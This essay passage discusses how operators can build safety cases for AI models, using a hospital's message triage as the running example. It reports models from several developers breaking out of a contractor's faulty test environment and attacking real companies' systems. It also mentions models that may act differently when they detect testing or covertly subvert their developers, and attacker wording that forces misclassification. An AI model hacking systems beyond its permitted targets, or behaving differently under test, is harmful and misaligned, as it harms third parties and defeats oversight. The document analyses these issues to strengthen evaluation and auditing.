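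Somebody also has to decide to lower the safeguards for a test. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company governs that decision. A developer that cannot name who approved a test without safeguards probably also cannot name who checked the containment.

### One fault at four developers

OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July and published it on 4 August. Its model had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Meta published its case on 5 August. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and did not name the model, though The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. Heather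 Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said the model had stopped each time, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*.

The developers shared the fault because Irregular, their common contractor, had used the same flawed testing setup for several customers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If one company builds the tests for four developers, a mistake in them can affect all four results, so the results are not four independent pieces of evidence. A buyer comparing models would have had no reason to suspect this, since it would have seen four system cards from four different developers.

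Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the episode was about supplier management, not four developers losing control of their models. This is right about the open connection but judges the models too leniently. Anthropic found in September that several models had encountered evidence that their targets were real, and that these models did not all respond in the same way.

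It is also unclear how far the fault extended. Irregular wrote that the problem originated in a single evaluation scenario, and told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same" issue as Anthropic's, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). But Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. In Google's case, TechCentral.ie describes several fictional companies that shared names with real ones, but Irregular's post-mortem mentions only one. The accounts are consistent if the shared fault was the open connection and the scenarios varied, but not if a single scenario caused the problem. Customers need to know which is true, because they may have used Irregular's other scenarios.

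### Why the public learned of it over seven weeks

Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Each developer could then decide whether and when to go public. Google's confirmation came on 18 September, 50 days after Anthropic's first disclosure on 30 July.

Irregular knew the most about the whole pattern but was in the worst position to publish it, because the information concerned its customers. It wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment before publishing its post-mortem, but Google said nothing for another five weeks. Either Irregular did not consider Google a relevant customer or its statement was wrong.

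Google said its safety measures had worked, since Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. Google informed federal agencies and the owners of the affected sites. But Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for disclosing the incidents late and ruling out a more serious problem too quickly, RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* reported.

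Her first criticism is the stronger one. Google's explanation is about whether Gemini behaved well, but the faulty test environment also mattered to Google's customers and other developers. For example, a hospital whose provider cited tests by the same contractor needed to know about the fault regardless of how well Gemini had behaved.

The post-mortem was thin. It has no timeline of the faults and doesn't say who is responsible for the fixes. A critic named Woodward told The Record that an outside reader could not falsify anything in it. Irregular describes the faulty exercise and some of the planned changes in useful detail. But when it says there are "no active issues today", it is vouching for its own assurance work. In a safety case, that statement should count as an unsupported claim until someone else has checked it.

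### A right to have past tests traced

A commentary in SC Media, a computer security trade publication, suggests that buyers of AI tests ask whether an evaluator could tell them if their tests had run in an environment that was set up wrongly, even if it discovered the mistake three months later.

To make that possible, the commentary proposes that the evaluator keep a dated record of every run. The record would contain:

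- the version of the test environment and the network access that was actually in effect;
- the permitted targets;
- the model and its safeguards;
- whether the customer shared the environment with others;
- a reference to the stored evidence.

The contract would then require the evaluator to report a serious fault in any configuration that the customer's tests had used, even if it found the fault while working for someone else. It would also give the customer the right to ask the evaluator to trace past runs and say which ones the fault affected.

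Contracts usually cover only a single engagement, and under those terms a customer hears of a problem if its own data leaked. The proposal would have helped even Anthropic, which had all its own transcripts but whose first search missed a set of runs with internet access. With a reliable record of network access for each run, Anthropic could have looked those runs up.

For the first item in the list, the evaluator has to measure the actual connection at the start of each run and store the measurement. Before July, people believed the network was isolated, and if the record had only captured that belief, the runs that went wrong would have been cleared.

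Traceability costs money, mostly for storing logs and for linking the team that runs tests to the team that maintains the machines. An evaluator might also object that tracing exposes other customers' business, but it can tell one customer whether its runs used a faulty version without mentioning anyone else. The hospital, however, has no contract with Irregular or any other evaluator and may not know their names. The right to tracing therefore protects only developers unless the hospital's provider also has a duty to pass the notice on and to say which published results the fault affects.

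### Nimrod: an endorsement without an examination

Irregular did run its tests, but on faulty equipment. A safety case can also fail when its documents are in order and an independent party has endorsed them, but nobody has properly examined them. The British Ministry of Defence learned this from the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded that fuel had most probably escaped during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct, a danger that had been present in the design for decades.

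The ministry had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod a few years before the accident. BAE Systems, the aerospace company responsible for the design, did most of the work, and QinetiQ, a defence research company, acted as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard at the duct was in both groups. At meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and did not tell the ministry how many hazards remained.

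A careful reader of the reports could have found the open hazards. Haddon-Cave, who called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", found that the ministry's project team had not read the reports carefully and that QinetiQ had not read them. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting but later endorsed the work. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for about thirty years.

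QinetiQ advised the ministry, which was the customer, and was independent of the company that wrote the safety case. It was free to object, but the arrangement failed because QinetiQ did not read the reports. An operator citing an outside endorsement should record which documents the reviewer read, which results they checked, and which problems were still open at the time. If the operator cannot find this out, the endorsement deserves no weight.

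Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry for failing to act as an intelligent customer, the standard that British nuclear regulators apply to licensees. He recommended that safety cases be home-grown, meaning written by the people who run the system rather than by contractors. The hospital can write the part about its own inbox but not the part about the model, so it should ask for the provider's list of open problems. DeepMind did better than BAE Systems here, because it published unresolved doubts about its own argument.

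### The audit arrangements of late 2026

After the summer's incidents, AI developers gave outsiders far more access than before. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to independent assessment of their safety controls.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, which gives six METR employees roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's staff may share almost everything except user data, legal material and model architecture. METR will publish its analysis, and Anthropic may ask it to redact information only in categories fixed beforehand. Anthropic has also approached Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face, and plans three tiers of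 evaluators with different access and publication rights.

METR has a separate agreement to investigate the four hacking incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic has said METR can have as much time as it considers necessary. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which matters because Anthropic's first search left some out.

OpenAI has agreements of its own with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, the assessors may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training and test data, and monitoring systems, as ITPro reported. The four organisations will do quite different jobs:

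| Organisation | Work at OpenAI | Nearest purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judges whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Robustness |
| METR | Assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Robustness and confirmation |
| Transluce | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Confirmation |
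| Goodfire | Analyses models during training to help with debugging and alignment | Supplementation |

OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will also publish findings. The work may well make the models safer, but a customer would be wrong to count it as a fourth independent verdict, just as the hospital would be wrong to treat help with writing a test as a second opinion.

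These agreements give evaluators access but have not yet produced evidence. A safety case can cite what the evaluators eventually find, with the version tested and the date, but it can't cite their access as evidence.

Illinois's SB 315 deals with outside audits of large frontier developers. California's AB 1405, as considered in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. The first addresses whether developers hire auditors and the second whether those auditors are any good, so neither can replace the other. Under either measure, an auditor would have caught Irregular's fault only by examining the test environment as well as the developer.

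### Who pays the evaluator

The objection to evaluators paid by developers is that they have an incentive to be lenient, because a developer can choose a more lenient evaluator next time. In August, Irregular held back its post-mortem out of respect for its customers' own processes, while organisations that relied on those customers' test results waited for an explanation. This fits the concern, though it proves nothing about Irregular's tests.

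Anthropic's terms partly address the objection. According to Punto Informatico, evaluators must not hold shares in the company or receive funding from it. Such a rule can be hard to apply. Nvidia, which sells AI developers much of their computing hardware, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, one of the organisations Anthropic approached. An evaluator can therefore acquire an interest in the AI industry's growth without owning shares in the developer it examines.

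Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access to unreleased models, which the developer can decline to renew. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that the arrangement raises questions about independent oversight even though it gives METR such broad access. Evaluators who work beside a company's researchers for months may also come to see its problems as the company does, a familiar risk with resident inspectors in other industries.

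Defenders of close arrangements between evaluators and developers argue that distance is worse, because an evaluator who only sends questions to a finished model learns little about how it came to behave as it does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security likened such questioning to reviewing someone's homework, and closer access to seeing how they reached the answers. John Strand, who owns another security firm, hoped that Anthropic's arrangement would become standard. There is also a case for letting developers pay evaluators, because testing a frontier model takes scarce specialists and a great deal of computing. If developers may not pay, governments, donors or customers must, and the Frontier Model Forum already finds few organisations that can do the work.

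Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs made a different criticism in the same article. He welcomed METR's access but argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell replied that large banks get teams of resident examiners, who are rotated. Six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, so they will leave much of it unread. He suggested treating the results as those of a pilot. This seems right, and would be even if METR's funding raised no concerns. QinetiQ's failure on the Nimrod was also a failure of attention, whatever its financial position.

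An evaluator's own security and equipment also need checking, since it may have access to unreleased models. METR has been fairly open about this. On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers had stolen a key it used for public models, and that in May others had probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. METR also reported that an initial scan of its past evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's initial scan missed an incident, so METR's result is reassuring but provisional.

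Who funded a test matters less when the operator can check the result itself. The hospital can test a claimed miss rate of 4 in 1,000 on its own old messages, and if the figure holds, who paid for the original test makes little difference. But the hospital cannot repeat Apollo's work on whether OpenAI's training gave a model an incentive to subvert its developers' control. For that claim, it depends almost entirely on Apollo's competence, access and freedom to publish an unwelcome answer, and it should ask about all three before citing the report.

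## How can an operator show a safety margin for a model it cannot inspect?

The hospital can check a claimed miss rate on its own old messages, but it has to decide how many messages are enough and how much room to leave for error. Engineers call that room a safety margin, and for most equipment they find it by comparing the equipment's strength with the load it must carry. If a crane hook breaks at ten tonnes and the crane never lifts more than two, the hook is five times as strong as it has to be. It will still hold if the steel is somewhat weaker or the load somewhat heavier than expected.

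Engineers often derate a component as well, which means running it below its maker's limit. A designer might put only 25 volts across a capacitor rated for 50. Engineers also look for cliff edges, where a system fails suddenly just beyond its design limit. A five-metre flood wall can keep a pump room dry in a 4.9-metre flood and leave every pump under water in a 5.1-metre flood. The operator of a nuclear plant would want to know about that cliff edge, even if it never expects a flood above five metres.

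A language model has no breaking load, so the hospital compares the worst miss rate it can tolerate, 1 in 1,000 urgent messages, with the worst rate it is justified in expecting, given its evidence. The margin is the gap between the two rates. It depends on the evidence as much as on the model, so the hospital cannot show a margin for an untested model, even an excellent one.

The hospital can derate a model by giving it easier work than the provider says it can do. For example, it could send every message above 300 words to a nurse, even if the provider's figures cover messages of up to 1,000 words. It can also look for cliff edges by testing messages just outside the provider's conditions of use. Suppose 2% of urgent messages contain a sentence or two of Spanish, and the model misses 1 in 20 of those. These misses alone produce a miss rate of 0.02 × 1/20 = 1/1,000, which is the hospital's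 whole limit.

### Testing without a failure

The most direct way to justify a miss rate is to have the model sort a large number of urgent messages and miss none. Let p be the chance that the model misses an urgent message picked at random. If the messages are independent of one another, the chance that it sorts n of them correctly in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants n to be so large that a model at its limit would probably have missed at least one. If C is the confidence it wants, then:

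(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, n is 2,995. At 20 urgent messages a day, the model would have to go about 150 days without a miss. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would need 29,956 messages, or more than four years' worth. At 95% confidence n is always close to 3/p, so a limit ten times as strict needs about ten times as many messages. The "proven in use" rule for cars is based on the same reasoning.

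The 95% means that a model with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A model that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the model was to be good enough before the test.

A model needs to be much better than the limit to have a fair chance of passing. One that misses 1 in 2,000 urgent messages has a real margin of two, but it would pass the 2,995-message test, which allows no misses, only 22% of the time. One that misses 1 in 10,000 would pass 74% of the time. The hospital can instead allow one miss in a longer test of about 4,740 messages, but it has to choose that rule before it starts. If it extends the test only after seeing a miss, it gives a bad model a second chance, and its confidence is lower than 95%.

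Published medical tests are usually far too small to show a safety margin. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 50 written cases, some with misleading details. Such a test can compare models and reveal obvious weaknesses. But even if all 50 cases had been urgent and a model had sorted every one correctly, the result would support only the claim that the model misses fewer than about 1 in 17 urgent cases.

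### What the test takes for granted

The test messages have to be of the same kinds, and in the same proportions, as those the model will sort in use, which is hard to arrange when patients can write anything. A model with no misses in the whole test may also be less reliable on some kinds of message. If 60 of the 2,995 messages concern infants, the test supports only the claim that the miss rate for infants is below about 1 in 20. A test on 150 days of messages from September to January also leaves out messages sent in summer.

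Somebody also has to know the right answer for every message. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) states this as the assumption of a perfect oracle, which reports a failure if and only if there was one. At the hospital, the oracle would be the clinicians, who would have to read about 150,000 messages to find 2,995 urgent ones, or else trust the labels that staff gave the messages at the time. Trusting the labels is risky because any urgent message that staff overlooked is archived as routine, so the test would leave out the messages that are hardest to recognise.

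If an operator uses a second language model to grade the first, the grades can be too high. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it shared the mistake. A hospital that used one model to grade another would therefore miss the errors that both models make.

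Independence is easier to manage. Ten messages from one patient about the same rash provide less evidence than ten from different patients, so the hospital should remove near-duplicates. Conventional software that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever they recur exactly, as Bishop and colleagues note, but many language models choose their words partly at random and may put the same message in a different queue tomorrow. The test still works if the hospital runs each message once, with the settings it will use on the ward, because p then includes the randomness. Running one message 3,000 times would measure the failure rate for that message only.

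Remote services most clearly violate the assumption that the model stays the same. If the provider changes the model on day 100, the first 2,000 results come from a model that no longer sorts the hospital's messages, so the count restarts at zero.

### Doubt about the supplier's claim

Suppose the provider claims a miss rate of 1 in 2,000. The hospital would have a margin of two if that rate held there, but its safety case has to allow for the possibility that it may not.

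Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out how much difference a small doubt can make. Let y be the claimed miss rate and x the chance that the true rate is worse. If an expert will commit to those two numbers and nothing more, the cautious course is to assume the worst in each case. When the claim holds, the miss rate is as high as the claim permits, y. When it does not hold, the model misses every urgent message. The expected rate is then:

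(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With y = 0.0005 and x = 0.01, the result is 0.0105. A hospital that is 99% sure the miss rate is at most half its limit can therefore justify only a rate of about 1 in 95, ten times that limit. Nearly all of that rate comes from the 1% of doubt, which would leave it at 1 in 100 even if the provider claimed that its model never missed anything. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an expert with evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would need to be 99.91% sure of it to rely on a rate of 1 in 1,000.

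A doubt of 1% is small, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) shows how quickly small doubts add up when a claim rests on several others. The hospital might doubt that the provider used the same definition of "urgent", that it tested the version it now serves, that its test messages were new to the model, and that its markers were competent. If the hospital gives each of these four claims a 0.25% chance of being false, the total is already 1%.

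Experts also tend to state a confident judgement without working out what it implies. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 of them to judge a safety function based on a nuclear case study. Three thought it very unreliable. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, but their answers implied an average failure rate of about 1 in 100. The average was that high because their answers left a small chance that the system was very bad.

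The formula gives such a high worst case because it allows for the possibility that the model misses every urgent message. A brief test would expose such a model, so Bishop and colleagues calculated how the worst case falls as a system handles more demands without failing. The table gives their results for a claim of 1 in 2,000, in misses per 1,000 urgent messages. The hospital's limit is 1 miss per 1,000.

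| Urgent messages sorted without a miss | 90% sure of the claim | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.5 | 50.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 1.28 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

A hospital that is 99% sure of the claim gets within its limit after ten messages, half a day's worth. Ten correct answers practically rule out a model that misses everything. The worst remaining possibility is a model that misses about 1 in 11, which would still pass ten tests about 39% of the time. This possibility adds roughly 0.01 × 1/11 × 0.39 = 0.00035 to the claimed 0.0005, for a total of 0.00085, shown as 0.85 in the table.

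Ten messages can't simply replace the 2,995, because the shorter test starts from a 99% chance that the provider's claim is true, whereas the longer one gives the claim no credit. The hospital has to be able to say where the 99% came from. It might come from an outside evaluation of the right version on similar messages, but it must not come from the ten messages themselves, or the hospital would count them twice. By the same method, an operator that gave the claim only an even chance of being true would need about 560 messages without a miss. Also, the table concerns the expected chance of a miss on the next message, whereas the longer test supports a statement about the model's underlying miss rate.

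Bishop and colleagues point out that their figure can never fall below the original claim, however long the system works without failing, because the expert has not said how likely the system is to be better than claimed. They also warn against using the figure to calculate the chance of handling many future messages without a miss, which needs a separate worst-case calculation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) develops the method further and warns more generally that whether a starting belief is cautious depends on the claim it has to support and on the later test results.

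### A backstop that the hospital owns

The hospital can also leave its doubts about the model unresolved and use a backstop, which is a second check, such as the keyword filter described earlier, that finds messages the model has put in the wrong queue. If the backstop catches 95% of the model's misses, the worst-case rate falls from 0.0105 to about 0.00052, which is within the limit. If it catches only 80%, the rate is about 0.0021, or about twice the limit. To meet the limit, the backstop has to catch slightly more than 90% of the misses.

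British regulators accepted a similar argument for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The designers wanted to claim that the software in its main protection system would fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. As Bishop and colleagues recount, experts could not agree that the evidence was good enough. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system, for which the designers could claim higher reliability. Later tests supported the 1 in 1,000 figure. For claims that depend mainly on expert judgement and on having followed a standard, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a larger discount, perhaps a factor of 100.

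The hospital should own its backstop because it can then read every rule in the keyword filter, and nobody else can change them. The hardware system at Sizewell helped for the same reason. A safety filter from the model provider may change at the same time as the model and may share its faults.

But it is difficult to show that the backstop catches 95% of the *model's misses*. By the failure-free rule, the hospital would need to see it catch 59 out of 59 misses. At the claimed rate, the model misses one urgent message every 100 days, so this would take 16 years.

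There is a way round part of this. Suppose the hospital runs the filter on all its old urgent messages and finds that it recognises 95% of them. Then the filter and the model together cannot miss more than 5% of urgent messages, however bad the model is and whichever messages it gets wrong. If the provider's claim holds, the combined rate is no worse than 0.0005, even if the filter is useless against the model's rare and subtle misses. The worst case is now:

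0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000995

This is only just within the limit and treats the 95% as certain, so the hospital would want a better filter or less doubt before relying on it. But the calculation needs no assumption about which messages the two have in common, and the hospital can measure the filter's performance on ordinary urgent messages in a few days.

A human backstop is more flexible but takes more staff time. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, a study of triage for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, notes that the practices serving these patients are often short of the staff who first sort messages. That shortage is why practices are interested in these tools. Having a nurse reread the whole routine queue would be a strong backstop, but it would leave the hospital little reason to have bought the model.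 Having a nurse reread a random tenth of the queue is useful for estimating the miss rate, but it is far too weak as a backstop because it can catch at most about a tenth of the misses.

### Two models from different suppliers

The hospital might instead buy a second model from another supplier and treat a message as urgent if either model flags it. Suppose each model misses 1 in 100 urgent messages. If they fail independently, both will miss 1 in 10,000, which is a tenth of the miss rate the hospital can accept.

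Now suppose a tenth of each model's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of wording that neither model handles. These shared misses make up 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of urgent messages. The remaining misses coincide by chance at a rate of 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about 1 in 900, which is just outside the limit and about 11 times the rate if the models were independent. A third model with the same overlap would hardly help, because it would remove only the chance coincidences and leave the rate at about 1 in 1,000.

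The hospital itself can cause both models to make the same mistake, even if it bought them from different companies. For example, if it gives both the same instructions, and these do not mention that a fever in an infant is urgent, both may put messages about infant fevers in the routine queue.

Using two models does not shorten the test the hospital needs, unless it assumes something about their shared errors. It still has to show a combined miss rate of 1 in 1,000, so it still needs 2,995 urgent messages, and at least one model must flag each of them. The test would at least give some evidence of how often the models miss the same message. Each model would miss about 30 of the messages, and if their errors were independent, they would probably have no misses in common. If a tenth of the misses were shared, the hospital should expect about three in common.

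### How often language models share errors

Software engineers have known for 40 years that programmers working separately can still make the same mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 27 students at two American universities each wrote the same anti-missile program without talking to one another. The programs were good, and six of them never failed in a million tests. But in 1,255 of the tests, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as often as expected if their failures had been independent.

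About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in Knight and Leveson's first analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways in which they can. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They limited their conclusion to this one program and did not claim that using several versions never works. Some supporters of the technique attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson wrote a reply.

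Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They obtained 48 working programs by varying the agent, the model and the programming language. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contained them. An ambiguity in the specification caused some of the other shared failures.

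Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The gain came largely from outvoting unusually bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs had made. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting achieved only about 44% of the gain it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

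Errors also overlap outside programming. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company overlapped more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get a pair whose remaining errors are unusually alike.

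*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 when small models made rough numerical estimates. N estimates with correlation ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.59, 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

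Neither correlation measures how often two models will miss the same urgent message. Many of these studies measure whether models give the *same* wrong answer, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) refines that measure by subtracting the agreement that chance and tempting wrong answers would produce. But an urgent message can be missorted in only one way, so the hospital needs to know how often both models are wrong at once. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. In its tests of how well models judge what their teammates know, case difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if the models erred independently. The example above, in which a tenth of misses are shared, corresponds to a factor of 10.8. That is within this range and so is a reasonable figure for planning,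 though sorting messages is a different task.

Pairwise figures can mislead for larger groups too. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of hard mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of them, about 2.5 times the share that the correlations between pairs would predict. This rests on only 17 problems, so the factor is uncertain. But Chen also proves that groups of three or more models can have identical pairwise correlations and still differ in how often they all fail together. The hospital should count joint misses on its own messages instead of calculating them from a published correlation.

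The way the hospital combines the models matters as much as the overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A lawyer cannot use that, because nobody knows in advance which model is right, but the hospital can have a nurse look at every message that any model calls urgent. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the nurse's time. Treating a message as urgent when either model flags it is therefore a much better rule for the hospital than a majority vote, as long as false alarms do not overload the urgent queue.

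### Where the numbers mislead

All of these calculations assume that messages arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them deliberately. If someone finds a form of words that makes the model mark anything as routine, they can use it every time, and 2,995 ordinary messages would probably not have contained it. The same wording may work on two models. The hospital can report how many attempts a skilled tester needed to find such a wording, but it should not add that result to the miss rate as though an attack were a random event.

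Tests also provide little evidence about a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Bishop and colleagues' table shows doubt shrinking quickly, but testing removes only doubts about faults that a test could expose. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the model sorts messages well in tests but badly on the ward. That 0.1% remains however many tests the model passes. Adding it to the claimed 0.05% gives a worst-case rate of 0.15%, or 1 in 667, which is outside the limit. The hospital can reduce this doubt by running the model on live messages for some months while staff go on sorting them as before. The model then receives the same input as it would in use, so it has few clues that it is being tested. A backstop also helps, because it works the same way whatever caused the miss.

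For rare catastrophes, the failure-free rule mainly shows that testing cannot provide the evidence. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They added that running several versions does not solve the problem, since at such rates no experiment could show that the versions fail independently. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a limit of one in ten million a year. To support that limit with 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. Any argument for such a limit has to depend on what the model cannot do and on the barriers around it, and the developer cannot check those claims by counting failures.

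## How can an operator tell that the supplied model has changed?

The hospital's test results apply to one particular model. If the provider changes that model, the hospital has to start counting failure-free messages again. But the hospital may not notice the change, because a provider can change a service without changing the name customers use for it.

### What can change behind one name

A model's name covers more than its weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists other layers that shape an answer, including hidden instructions that the provider adds to each request, documents that the service looks up, filters, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and the software and hardware that run it. Providers update these layers on their own schedules, often without changing the name. A hosting company may also serve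 a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, or send some requests to a different model.

Many such changes are sensible. If someone finds a new way to attack a model, the provider may add a filter overnight, and most customers would want that. But a stricter filter might also block a message from a patient who describes taking too many pills.

In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days and explained that the model's training had given too much weight to users' short-term approval, as Ristea and Mavroudis recount. The model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

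Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that occurred without any change to the model's weights. From 5 August 2025, the first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

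Anthropic's own evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company investigated only after user complaints had mounted. The effect also depended on the host, so a test through one host would have been poor evidence about another. At its peak, the routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's.

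Anthropic told customers about two of the faults at least a month after the first began, in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page. The notice gave 4 September as the end of the routing fault, but according to the post-mortem, the fix did not reach all of Amazon's service until 18 September.

Such a fault could push the hospital's miss rate over its limit overnight. For example, the model might miss 1 in 2,000 urgent messages when they are routed correctly, but 1 in 100 when they go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of messages are misrouted, the overall miss rate is 0.992 × 0.0005 + 0.008 × 0.01 = 0.00058, which is within the limit of 0.001. If 16% are misrouted, it is 0.84 × 0.0005 + 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.00202, about twice the limit.

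### What a fixed version promises

Providers often sell dated versions of a model alongside a general name that moves to newer versions. OpenAI, for example, has offered both "gpt-4o" and "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", and customers widely treat the dated name as referring to a fixed model. The hospital should use a dated name, but the filters, serving software and hardware can still change under it.

OpenAI has returned a code with some answers, meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes by repeatedly sending the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names. The most stable name, a dated version from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one came with only 18.8% of its answers. The dated version of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different codes.

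A new code need not mean different behaviour, and OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 19 OpenAI services with a sensitive test of the model's outputs and found no lasting change. The two studies covered different months, but together they suggest that the codes change too often to be a useful alarm. OpenAI now marks the code as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

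Providers also retire fixed versions, so the operator needs to know what will happen to its requests when they do. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected the switch from outside and then found it in the company's public changelog. A customer who had not read the changelog would have kept receiving answers. The hospital would be safer with an error message, because its staff would notice that the service had stopped.

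If the hospital downloads the weights, it can check the file's fingerprint and keep the model for as long as it likes. It still has to freeze the serving software and settings, since Anthropic's faults arose there. It also has to fix security problems itself, and a frozen model keeps any flaws it had at download.

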